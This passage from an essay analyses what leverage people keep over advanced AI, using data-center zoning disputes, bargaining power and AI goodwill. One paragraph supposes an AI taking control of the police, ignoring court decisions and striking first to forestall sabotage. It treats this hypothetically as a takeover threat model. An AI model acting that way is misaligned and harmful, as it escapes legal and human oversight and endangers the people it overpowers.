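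Refusal also has to come early. It would hurt a company most after construction has begun, but by then the law may no longer allow it. Giella (2026), in *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*, describes a dispute in Trenton, Ohio, where about 80% of voters backed a ban on data centers that need more than 25 megawatts. The developer Prologis, which was already building a 250-megawatt data center there, sued the city nine days later. It argued that Ohio law protects a project once the city has issued permits and the company has spent heavily in reliance on them. Prologis says it has spent more than $42 million. In Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, planners approved a data center under the old rules because the developers had applied before the city changed them.

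Higher levels of government could bypass local voters. The White House wants data centers on federal land, and *Democrats in Washington Move to Ban Data Centers on Public Lands* (Olalde, 2026) reports that a government study found that an area nearly the size of Montana might be suitable. About a dozen Democrats in Washington are trying to ban such construction or to investigate whether the Trump administration stands to profit from it. States could also override their towns, as some have done to get housing built, but this is unlikely because data centers are so unpopular, according to Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026). Local voters' power to block data centers therefore depends partly on national and state politics, and would be much weaker if those changed.

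All of this works against companies because they obey zoning boards and judges, even while challenging their decisions. An AI that had taken control of the police could ignore those decisions. Against such an AI, people would have to rely on the cost of conflict (C in the earlier inequality). They could raise C by halting or damaging AI infrastructure, even if nobody needed their work. Assadi notes that insurgents have often inflicted heavy losses on a much stronger enemy, though his argument does not depend on this. But this protection would weaken as AI systems grew richer and automated their security, and the threat of sabotage could give an AI a reason to strike first.

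### Goodwill

An AI that cared about people might treat them well without needing or fearing them, as parents look after a baby. Many of the horses left in rich countries survive because people enjoy keeping them, though tractors have taken over their work. Even a little goodwill could be enough. Suppose an AI could gain 50 units of value by taking people's land, and they would lose 1,000. If it gave their losses a tenth of the weight of its own gains, it would count the harm as 100, more than the 50 it would gain, and leave the land alone.

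Goodwill can protect people better than bargaining power does, but it gives them no way to enforce anything. The Roman plebeians could choose to march out of the city, whereas a baby cannot make its parents care. People would likewise have no remedy if an AI's values changed or its successor had different ones. Hanson prefers to rely on law because people with very different values can live under the same laws. AI systems would still have to enforce those laws on each other, which they might do out of self-interest, as Assadi hopes, or because they cared about humans.

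*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because the AI might be wiser and less selfish than human leaders. That could be true, but people would have to judge the AI correctly before they gave up the means to correct it. While AI companies still need permits, workers and customers, the public can demand a say in how the companies train their AI and whom it serves. An AI loyal only to its company or to a head of state could care about its owner and treat everyone else only as well as that owner wished.
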